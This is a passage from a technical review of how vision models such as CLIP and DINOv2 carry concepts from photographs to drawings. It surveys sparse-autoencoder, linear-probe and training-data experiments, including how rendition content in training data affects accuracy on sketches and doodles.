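| Flowers102 (flowers) | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.32 / 88.07 |
| DTD (textures) | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.12 / 75.17 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.61 / 73.07 |

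On flowers, accuracy rose by almost 32 points while the active features barely changed. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mainly connects existing concepts to the right classes. When they kept only the same number of top features for both versions of CLIP, the adapted version classified more accurately. Changing the class text vectors works much like changing the final weights of a concept bottleneck model.

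The new connections do not always help with classes that MaPLe was not trained on. On photographs of cars, accuracy for those classes fell from 66.46% to 60.63%.

None of the eleven collections consists of drawings or paintings. The paper uses ImageNet-Sketch only for example images for a few features. EuroSAT is the closest to a new image domain because its satellite images differ from ordinary photographs in source and viewpoint. It also had by far the most newly active features, although accuracy improved about as much on EuroSAT as on flowers. A larger change of domain may therefore require changes in the features as well as in their connections to classes, but one collection isn't enough evidence to establish this.

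The autoencoder can only find features it has already learned, so it might miss a concept that CLIP first learned during adaptation. To check, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on a version of CLIP adapted to ImageNet, and the removal tests gave consistent results. They did not repeat this check for EuroSAT, where new concepts seem most likely.

The conclusion also depends on leaving CLIP's weights fixed. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) examined fine-tuning, which changes those weights. An autoencoder trained on the original CLIP left 22% of the variation in that network's activations unexplained. For the fine-tuned network, the same autoencoder's figure was 128%, so its reconstructions were worse than none at all. Only 19% of the original features remained active after fine-tuning, but averaging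 the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks raised this to 43%.

The 19% figure is hard to interpret because the old autoencoder fits the new activations badly. If fine-tuning had merely rotated all the vectors, every concept would still be present, but the autoencoder's directions would no longer match them. Morelli and colleagues also compared the networks with centred kernel alignment, which measures whether the same images are similar to each other in both networks and is unaffected by rotation. The score fell from 1.00 to 0.40, so fine-tuning did more than rotate the vectors, but how many concepts it removed remains unclear.

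Their fine-tuning method penalises the network for activating features that were inactive before fine-tuning. It matched or exceeded the best existing methods on ImageNet and its shifted test sets. This fits the idea that reweighting existing features is often enough, at least for classes CLIP already represents well.

### Finding positions in two drawn worlds

A linear probe is a simpler way to look for a property inside a network. Researchers fit a weighted sum of the activations to a known quantity, such as how far left an object is. If the same weights also predict the quantity on images in another style, the network represents it in a similar direction in both styles.

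Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) tested this in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* They generated 10,000 scenes, each with four people and two animals, and rendered every scene in two styles, AquaWorld and WestWorld, with the objects in the same places. The main tests covered 12 numbers that give the positions of the people and animals, but not object parts. Both worlds are computer drawings, so the study does not test a move from photographs to drawings.

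The probes predicted positions from the activations of DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2, averaged over the patches. Within one world, the predicted and true positions had an average correlation of 0.91. When a probe fitted in one world predicted positions in the other, the correlation was 0.65. A network with the same design but random weights reached 0.51 within a world and 0.23 across worlds.

The untrained network is an important control because a probe can succeed without any learned concept. Given enough random functions of an image, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smoothly varying quantity. In these scenes, even a probe on the raw pixels of images shrunk to 32 × 32 explained 99.5% of the variation in position within a world, more than a probe on any trained network did.

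The probes in the next table were fitted more carefully, and this lowers DINOv3's correlation across worlds to 0.57. Each cell gives the result for the trained network, then for the untrained one. DeiT is a vision transformer trained to classify labelled images.

| Network | Variation explained within a world | Correlation across worlds |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 (patch average) | 0.93 / 0.59 | 0.57 / 0.15 |
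| DINOv2 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

All five trained networks do well within a world, but their results across worlds differ widely. Trained CLIP is barely better across worlds than untrained CLIP, and trained ResNet-50 is worse than untrained ResNet-50. So training on many images does not by itself make every property easier to transfer between styles.

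The result for CLIP is compatible with the crash feature, because a network can be consistent across styles for one kind of concept and inconsistent for another. Captions often mention crashes but rarely give an object's exact position, so CLIP's training does more to encourage a representation of crashes that holds across styles.

Correlation also doesn't detect errors of scale, so a probe whose predictions are all exactly ten times the true positions still has a perfect correlation with them. When Kutluozen and colleagues applied DINOv3's probes to the other world without adjusting the scale, the predictions were far worse than always guessing the average position. After they rescaled the predictions using half of the other world's images, the probes explained 16% of the variation in one direction of transfer and 31% in the other, compared with 1% and 2% for untrained networks. These figures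 use DINOv3's vector for the whole image, which transferred less well than the patch average. Errors of scale could also make a cut-off set on photographs fail on drawings, like the misplaced cut-offs in Schmalwasser and colleagues' test.

The animal positions transferred best, with a correlation of about 0.76 for DINOv3 and close to zero for the untrained network. The animals are a dolphin and a turtle in AquaWorld but two horses in WestWorld, so weights fitted to the position of a dolphin also tracked the position of a horse. DINOv3 may have a fairly general direction for where an animal is, or the probe may just be locating a small object, animal or not, since each animal moves within its own fixed strip of the scene.

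### Two runs on the same photographs can disagree

Researchers use probes to compare a quantity they already know. Sparse autoencoder features have no labels, so they are harder to match. Suppose a researcher trains one autoencoder on photographs and another on sketches, and a "round" feature in the first has no counterpart in the second. The change of style could be the cause, but the same mismatch can occur between two autoencoders trained on the same images.

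In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on language models, varying only the random starting weights. For an autoencoder with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs.

Li (2026) measured the effect in vision models in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. For each combination of network, layer and number of features, Li trained five autoencoders on the same 4,000 photographs and matched their features by direction. Li then removed a feature from the activations, separately removed its match from another run, and compared the changes in the network's output:

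error = Σ‖δ₂ − δ₁‖² / Σ‖δ₁‖²

Here δ₁ is the change from removing the original feature and δ₂ is the change from removing its match. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. If δ₂ has the same direction as δ₁ but half its size, the error is 0.25 and the pair just passes.

| Network and layer | Features in each autoencoder | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 (used to develop the test) | 6,144 | 41% |
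| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |

SigLIP is an image-text model similar to CLIP. When Li shuffled the matches among trained features, no pair passed, so the pairs that did pass before shuffling reflect real agreement. But most pairs failed in three of the four cases, even though the style did not change.

A comparison between styles therefore needs a baseline measured within one style. Suppose 41% of feature pairs match between two autoencoders trained on photographs, and 35% match between one trained on photographs and one trained on sketches. Without the baseline, a researcher might blame the change of style for all 65% of pairs that don't match, although 59% don't match even when both autoencoders are trained on photographs. The baseline must also use the same layer and number of features as the comparison between styles, since halving the number of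 features in layer 11 of DINOv2 raised the share of matching pairs from 41% to 70%.

The crash example lacks such a baseline. The autoencoder for DINOv2 had no close counterpart to CLIP's crash feature, but another run on DINOv2 might have found one.

Two features can point in similar directions but be active on different parts of an image, so similar directions alone don't establish a match. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with the closest agreement failed Li's test. Features can also agree because the autoencoders started training from the same values. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that this explained the stability of one supposedly more stable type of autoencoder. If the autoencoders for photographs and sketches start this way, their features may look more consistent than they are.

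Comparing groups of features may work better than comparing them one by one. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that features that change between runs often describe a structure that stays the same. For example, in two dimensions, one run might find the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another might find (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). No direction in the first run has an exact match in the second, but both pairs can describe every vector in the plane. The researchers also found that the features that recur carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the network's predictions.

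Researchers can avoid the matching problem by using one autoencoder for both styles. *EXPOSE* (2026) does this for microscope images of tissue from two scanners. It uses aligned pairs of images, one from each scanner, and trains a classifier to identify the scanner from the sparse features. Features with large weights in this classifier respond to the scanner, and the method can switch them off. Pairs of photographs and drawings with the same content would allow the same test for artistic style. Researchers should then train the autoencoder on both styles, since one trained only on photographs may lack features for things that appear only in drawings.

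## How does the training data decide whether a concept carries over?

CLIP classifies drawings far better than older networks trained on photographs, but most of this advantage disappears when its training data contain no drawings. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained one CLIP model on 57 million natural images, mostly photographs, and another on 57 million randomly sampled web images. The first model's accuracy on drawings, paintings and other renditions was 17.8%, compared with 39.6% for the second. On natural images the first was slightly better, at 39.7% against 37.0%.

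A model may therefore do well on sketches because it saw sketches in training. Suppose a concept classifier built on CLIP gives a cartoon deer a high score for "antlers". CLIP may have learned what antlers look like from photographs and recognised them in the cartoon. Or its training data may have included thousands of captioned cartoon deer, from which it learned the drawn version separately. In the second case, CLIP has not carried the concept over from photographs to cartoons, and there is little reason to expect "antlers" to work in a style missing from the training data.

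### Training CLIP without drawings

Mayilvahanan and colleagues started from a deduplicated version of LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. An annotator labelled 19,000 of the images as natural if their texture was fine and realistic, or as renditions if it was flat or simplified. The researchers trained classifiers on these labels to sort all 200 million images, and kept only those classified with high confidence. At least 7.9% of the collection, or about 16 million images, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet.

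They also cleaned the test sets. Of 1,000 images from DomainNet's painting domain, 101 were natural images, and of 1,000 from its "real" domain, 111 were renditions. The model trained on natural images scored 22.0% on the uncleaned renditions and 17.8% on the cleaned ones, so part of its apparent accuracy on renditions came from natural images misfiled as renditions.

All four models in the table trained on about 57 million images, and the scores are for the cleaned test sets.

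| Training images | Share of renditions | Accuracy on natural images (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | close to 0% | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 23% | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 28% | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample | about 8% to 14% | 37.0 | 39.6 |

The second row gives the cleanest comparison with the first because the two training sets differ only in the 13 million images that the researchers swapped, while the random sample also contains many ambiguous images, such as collages. The second model was more than twice as accurate as the first on renditions and lost less than a point on natural images. The model trained on the random sample did almost as well with only about 5 to 8 million renditions, so a moderate number of renditions brings most of the benefit.

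CLIP still learns something about drawings from photographs, since an accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance, which is below 1% on these test sets. Models that started with more natural images also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. But adding photographs alone did not close the gap. On most rendition test sets, models trained on natural images had only about 0.4 times the accuracy of models trained on random samples, throughout the range from 4 million to 57 million training images.

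An earlier study by some of the same researchers seemed to show the opposite, because CLIP stayed accurate on sketches after they removed LAION images that closely resembled those in the test sets. But the new classifiers found at least 11 million renditions in the remaining training set, so a model that had never seen a close match to a test sketch of a tractor may still have seen many other sketches of tractors.

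### Four mixtures of training images

Removing every rendition at once does not reveal which of them mattered. CLIP might need sketches of the very class in question, sketches of anything, or just enough variety in style. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, separated these possibilities by training CLIP from scratch on controlled mixtures. If the test is to recognise sketched dogs, the four mixtures are:

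- **Natural only:** photographs of cats and dogs.
- **Other styles:** photographs, paintings, clipart, infographics and doodles of cats and dogs, but no sketches.
- **Natural plus some sketches:** photographs of cats and dogs, and sketches of cats.
- **Other styles plus some sketches:** all the styles above for both animals, and sketches of cats.

A fifth model, trained on the last mixture with sketched dogs included, shows what accuracy is possible when nothing is missing.

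In the real experiment, 15 DomainNet classes, including lion, pizza, saxophone and tractor, correspond to the dogs, and the other 330 correspond to the cats. Kempf and colleagues used the same network (CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder), training procedure and test images throughout, and kept the mix of classes as similar as they could. They also kept the number of training images roughly constant, although the natural-only set was slightly smaller. Half the DomainNet captions named the style, as in "a sketch of a lion", and half used a neutral word such as "image". At test time, the model had to choose among all 345 classes, so random guessing would give 0.3% accuracy.

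The researchers repeated the experiment, using each of the five styles in turn as the test style. The table shows accuracy on the 15 classes, averaged over three runs.

| Training mixture | Sketch (%) | Clipart (%) | Painting (%) | Infographic (%) | Quickdraw (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 19.5 | 20.3 | 34.1 | 11.8 | 0.8 |
| Other styles | 30.1 | 27.4 | 33.8 | 13.6 | 4.8 |
| Natural plus some of the tested style | 19.2 | 17.1 | 31.4 | 10.8 | 2.0 |
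| Other styles plus some of the tested style | 28.1 | 27.6 | 34.6 | 12.7 | 1.7 |
| The same, with the tested classes included | 44.3 | 36.6 | 41.8 | 18.8 | 51.5 |

Adding images in other styles to the training data raised CLIP's accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1% without any sketches from DomainNet, and on clipart from 20.3% to 27.4%. This is good evidence that something learned from one kind of drawing carries over to another. But accuracy on paintings hardly changed, perhaps because paintings are about as detailed as photographs, so photographs had already taught CLIP most of what transfers.

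Training on styles similar to the test style helped most. When Kempf and colleagues added styles to the training set one at a time, clipart and paintings improved accuracy on sketches the most, while infographics and doodles helped little or slightly lowered it. Sketches improved accuracy on clipart the most. Doodles also helped with clipart, but much less once sketches were in the training set. The researchers suspect this is because the network learns about outlines from both.

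Accuracy on sketches was still 30.1%, 14 points below the 44.3% reached when the training data included sketches of the tested classes. When the researchers added those sketches in stages, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line, so a handful of examples was not enough to close the gap.

### Why sketches of some classes can hurt the others

Adding sketches of 330 classes to the training data lowered accuracy on sketches of the other 15 classes from 30.1% to 28.1%, although one would expect it to help. When the rest of the training data was only photographs, adding clipart of 330 classes lowered accuracy on clipart of the other 15 from 20.3% to 17.1%.

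The harm from adding some of the tested style is clearer when the training mixture has no other styles. Kempf and colleagues repeated the tests on sketches and clipart with two other image encoders, two larger base collections and a different loss function. Together with the original setup, this gives twelve comparisons without other styles and twelve with them. Adding some of the tested style to photographs lowered accuracy in ten of the twelve comparisons without other styles. The largest fall, from 48.3% to 41.7% on sketches, came with CC12M, a base collection of several million web images. When the training set already contained other styles, adding some of the tested style lowered accuracy in only five of the twelve comparisons, though it is still surprising that it didn't reliably help.

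The researchers propose that the model learns a shortcut of assigning sketches to the classes it has seen as sketches. Suppose a sketched dog has a similarity of 0.27 to the text "dog" and 0.25 to "cat", so the model would answer "dog". Training on sketched cats but never on sketched dogs might make pencil lines increase the similarity to "cat". If they add 0.03, that similarity rises to 0.28 and the model answers "cat", even though it may detect the dog's ears and muzzle as well as before.

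To test this, Kempf and colleagues replaced the training sketches with sketches of classes that are not in DomainNet. If the training sketches show only horses, and "horse" is not among the possible answers, the extra 0.03 can't produce a wrong answer. Accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9%, which closes more than half the gap to 44.3%.

The new sketches came from another collection, ImageNet-Sketch, so their greater variety could have produced some of this gain. Variety is unlikely to explain all of it, because when the researchers trained on both kinds of sketches and gradually removed classes that were possible answers, accuracy kept rising even though fewer classes had sketches. Letting the models choose among only the 15 tested classes would be a more direct check. If the shortcut is the main problem, the model that scored 28.1% should then do at least as well as the one that scored 30.1%.

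The result may also explain why CLIP still performed well after the earlier study removed near-copies from its training data. Kempf and colleagues point out that the remaining renditions, like their most successful mixture, covered many styles and included many drawn objects outside the tested classes. They add that other factors could have contributed. Developers can't easily copy this mixture, because they rarely know in advance which classes people will use CLIP to recognize.

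### Classifiers without captions

Captions might explain why CLIP benefits from varied styles, as Stevens and colleagues suggested for its crash feature. To test this, Kempf and colleagues trained ResNet-50 classifiers, which learn only from class labels, on the same mixtures. They merged the class lists of ImageNet and DomainNet by hand, which left 895 classes.

| Training mixture | Sketch: CLIP / classifier (%) | Clipart: CLIP / classifier (%) | Quickdraw: CLIP / classifier (%) |
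|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 19.5 / 15.0 | 20.3 / 17.6 | 0.8 / 0.7 |
| Other styles | 30.1 / 27.4 | 27.4 / 30.8 | 4.8 / 10.1 |
| Natural plus some of the tested style | 19.2 / 12.0 | 17.1 / 13.2 | 2.0 / 0.0 |
| Other styles plus some of the tested style | 28.1 / 22.2 | 27.6 / 25.0 | 1.7 / 0.7 |

The classifiers gained at least as much from other styles as CLIP did, so captions are not necessary for this kind of transfer. After training on natural images only, CLIP did better than the classifiers on all five styles. After training on every style except the tested one, the classifiers did better on all except sketches. These results, from Kempf and colleagues, don't fully support their claim that CLIP consistently outperforms the classifiers, which they suggest is because of its richer captions.

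Partial exposure hurts CLIP less than it hurts the classifiers. Adding some sketches lowered accuracy on the other sketches by 5.2 points for the classifier and 2.0 points for CLIP. An ordinary classifier's loss plausibly explains the shortcut. Every training sketch of a cat raises the score for "cat" and lowers the scores for all other classes, including "dog". No training sketch raises the score for "dog", so the network can reduce its loss by treating pencil lines as evidence against dogs. CLIP's loss has a similar effect, but it compares each image only with the captions in the current batch.

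### The failure on quickdraw

Transfer failed almost completely for only one style, the hasty doodles of quickdraw. When the training set included other styles and some doodles, CLIP correctly classified 50.7% of doodles from classes it had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% of doodles from classes it had not. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (2025) reports that pretrained CLIP also has low zero-shot accuracy on quickdraw, and suggests that its training data contained few similar images.

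The doodles contain enough information to identify many objects. Accuracy on doodles of the 15 tested classes reached 51.5% when training included such doodles. CLIP's training data may therefore explain the low scores of concept classifiers on quickdraw better than the doodles' lack of detail, which an earlier section tentatively gave as the reason.

Kempf and colleagues first suspected the captions. Half of them named the style, so CLIP could match a doodle to the word "doodle" and keep doodles apart from all other images. Doodles did form a separate group in CLIP's final image vectors. The researchers then trained a model with neutral captions only. The doodles moved closer to the other styles, but accuracy on the unseen classes fell to 0.7%. Making the final vectors more similar was not enough for the classes to carry over, so the researchers looked at earlier layers.

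### Measuring what two styles share inside the network

The first method compares the activations of one layer across two styles:

1. For each class, average the layer's activation vectors over its doodles, and separately over its clipart images.
2. Within each style, take the inner product of every pair of class averages. This gives a table showing which classes resemble each other, for example whether "tractor" is close to "truck".
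3. Compare the two tables with centred kernel alignment, the measure that Morelli and colleagues used to compare two networks.

If K is the table for doodles and L the table for clipart, the score is

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √[HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L)]

HSIC measures how strongly two tables vary together, much as covariance does for two lists of numbers. CKA works like the corresponding correlation and is close to 1 when classes that are neighbours in doodles are also neighbours in clipart.

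Two styles could have similar activations even if the network computes them in different ways. The second method therefore compares circuits, the groups of connected neurons that contribute most to the score for a class:

1. Estimate how much the score for "tractor" on doodled tractors would change if a neuron's activation were set to zero. Keep the top 10% of neurons in each layer.
2. For each of these neurons, find the three earlier neurons that influence it most, and record them as its connections.
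3. Build a circuit for clipart tractors in the same way.
4. In each layer, divide the number of neurons in both circuits by the number in at least one. Two random selections of 10% would overlap by about 5%.
5. Compare the connections with the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel, which gives a similarity between 0 and 1.

The kernel first labels each neuron with its position in the network. It then extends each label with the labels of the connected neurons, repeats this three times, and counts how many labels the two circuits share after each round. If neuron 17 belongs to both circuits but depends on neurons 3, 5 and 8 for clipart and on neurons 3, 5 and 9 for doodles, it counts as a match at the start and as a mismatch after the first round. Two circuits that connect the same neurons differently get a lower score than two that connect them in the same way.

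Quickdraw came last on all three measures. Its average circuit similarity to the other styles was 0.218, compared with 0.246 for infographics and 0.266 to 0.281 for paintings, photographs, sketches and clipart. Kempf and colleagues conclude that transfer requires enough shared features and circuits in a network's middle layers. In their view, CLIP learned a separate circuit for doodles, which works for the classes it has seen as doodles. For a class it hasn't seen as doodles, CLIP would have to rely on what it learned from other styles, which it can't access through the separate circuit.

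For styles where transfer works, sparse autoencoder features from the final vectors support the same conclusion. For each of the 15 classes, the researchers listed the features most often active in the tested style and counted how many were also on the lists for other styles. Training on other styles instead of natural images raised this overlap by 7.1 percentage points for clipart and 4.1 for sketches. When the training data also included some images of the tested style, the increases were smaller, at 6.9 and 3.4 points, even though those models were slightly more accurate. Models with more overlap generally transferred better, but overlap did not predict which of two similar models would do better.

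### Does low sharing cause the failure?

Circuit similarity varies much less across styles than accuracy does. Quickdraw's similarity of 0.218 is only about a fifth below the average of the other styles, while its accuracy is lower by a factor of ten or more. The two measures also rank the styles differently, since paintings had the highest accuracy of the five tested styles but a lower circuit similarity than sketches and clipart. With so few styles, one outlier can create the whole pattern.

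Low sharing could also accompany the errors without causing them. Doodles have thin lines and almost no colour or texture, so they may activate the early layers in an unusual way. This could make the circuits look different and also make the class hard to recognise.

The errors themselves are less likely to have lowered the similarity, although a circuit for the "tractor" score might well look unusual on images that the model doesn't recognise as tractors. Circuit similarity for doodles was almost as low for the classes seen as doodles in training (0.218) as for the unseen ones (0.211), even though the model classified 46.2% of the first group correctly and 0.7% of the second. This fits with a separate doodle circuit. It also means that a developer can't predict from a low similarity score alone whether the network will succeed on a given class.

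Researchers could learn more by changing how much doodle and clipart activations overlap than by measuring the overlap. Using only the 330 classes seen in both styles, they could learn a translation from doodle activations to clipart activations in a middle layer. They would then apply it to doodles of the other 15 classes and run the remaining layers on the result. If accuracy on these doodles rose from about 1% towards the level for clipart, missing overlap in that layer would be a cause of the failure. The control would be a translation fitted to mismatched classes.

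The opposite experiment would start from sketches, where transfer partly works. An added training loss could push the middle layers to process sketches separately while keeping accuracy on the 330 classes stable. If accuracy on the other 15 classes then fell, that would indicate that shared processing matters. Both experiments would have to act on the middle layers, because bringing the final vectors together was not enough in the model with neutral captions.

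A network can share features across domains and still keep information about style. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) trains CLIP's encoders to recognise the domain of an image and makes only the final classification independent of it, because CLIP may lose useful knowledge if training removes all traces of style.

### Larger collections and generated images

Kempf and colleagues used base collections of roughly 0.5 to 10 million images because they lacked the computing power for larger ones. For a larger version of the experiment, they suggest using the natural images that Mayilvahanan and colleagues selected from LAION as a base. Scale could change the details, since adding some images of the tested style to a varied mixture no longer hurt with CC12M, their largest collection. They think this is because CC12M already contains many sketches and clipart images.

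The combinations in the training data also matter in newer experiments on other tasks. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained image generators on part of a grid of properties and tested them on the missing combinations. Covering more combinations helped more than adding images of the same ones. If the same is true of classifiers, it would be better to collect 1,000 sketches as two for each of 500 classes than as 100 for each of ten. The shortcut complicates this advice, because the classifier could mistake a sketch of a left-out class for any of the sketched classes.

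*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) tested a vision model connected to a language model, both of which had already learned to represent zebras. The combined system still failed on zebras if the training data for the connection contained none. This gap is between images and words rather than between photographs and sketches, but in both cases learning the parts did not guarantee that the network could combine them.

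Developers who lack drawings can generate them. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) started with 20 photographs per class from DomainNet and used image generators to add pictures in other styles, with prompts such as "a sketch image of a tractor". Accuracy improved considerably on real clipart, paintings and sketches, but little on quickdraw, probably because the generators could not produce such simple line drawings. The generated sketches gave the classifier examples of the tested classes in something close to the tested style, although the paper counts the result as generalization to unseen domains because the classifier never trained on real images from them. Kempf and colleagues' models lacked such examples when they scored 28% to 30% instead of 44%.
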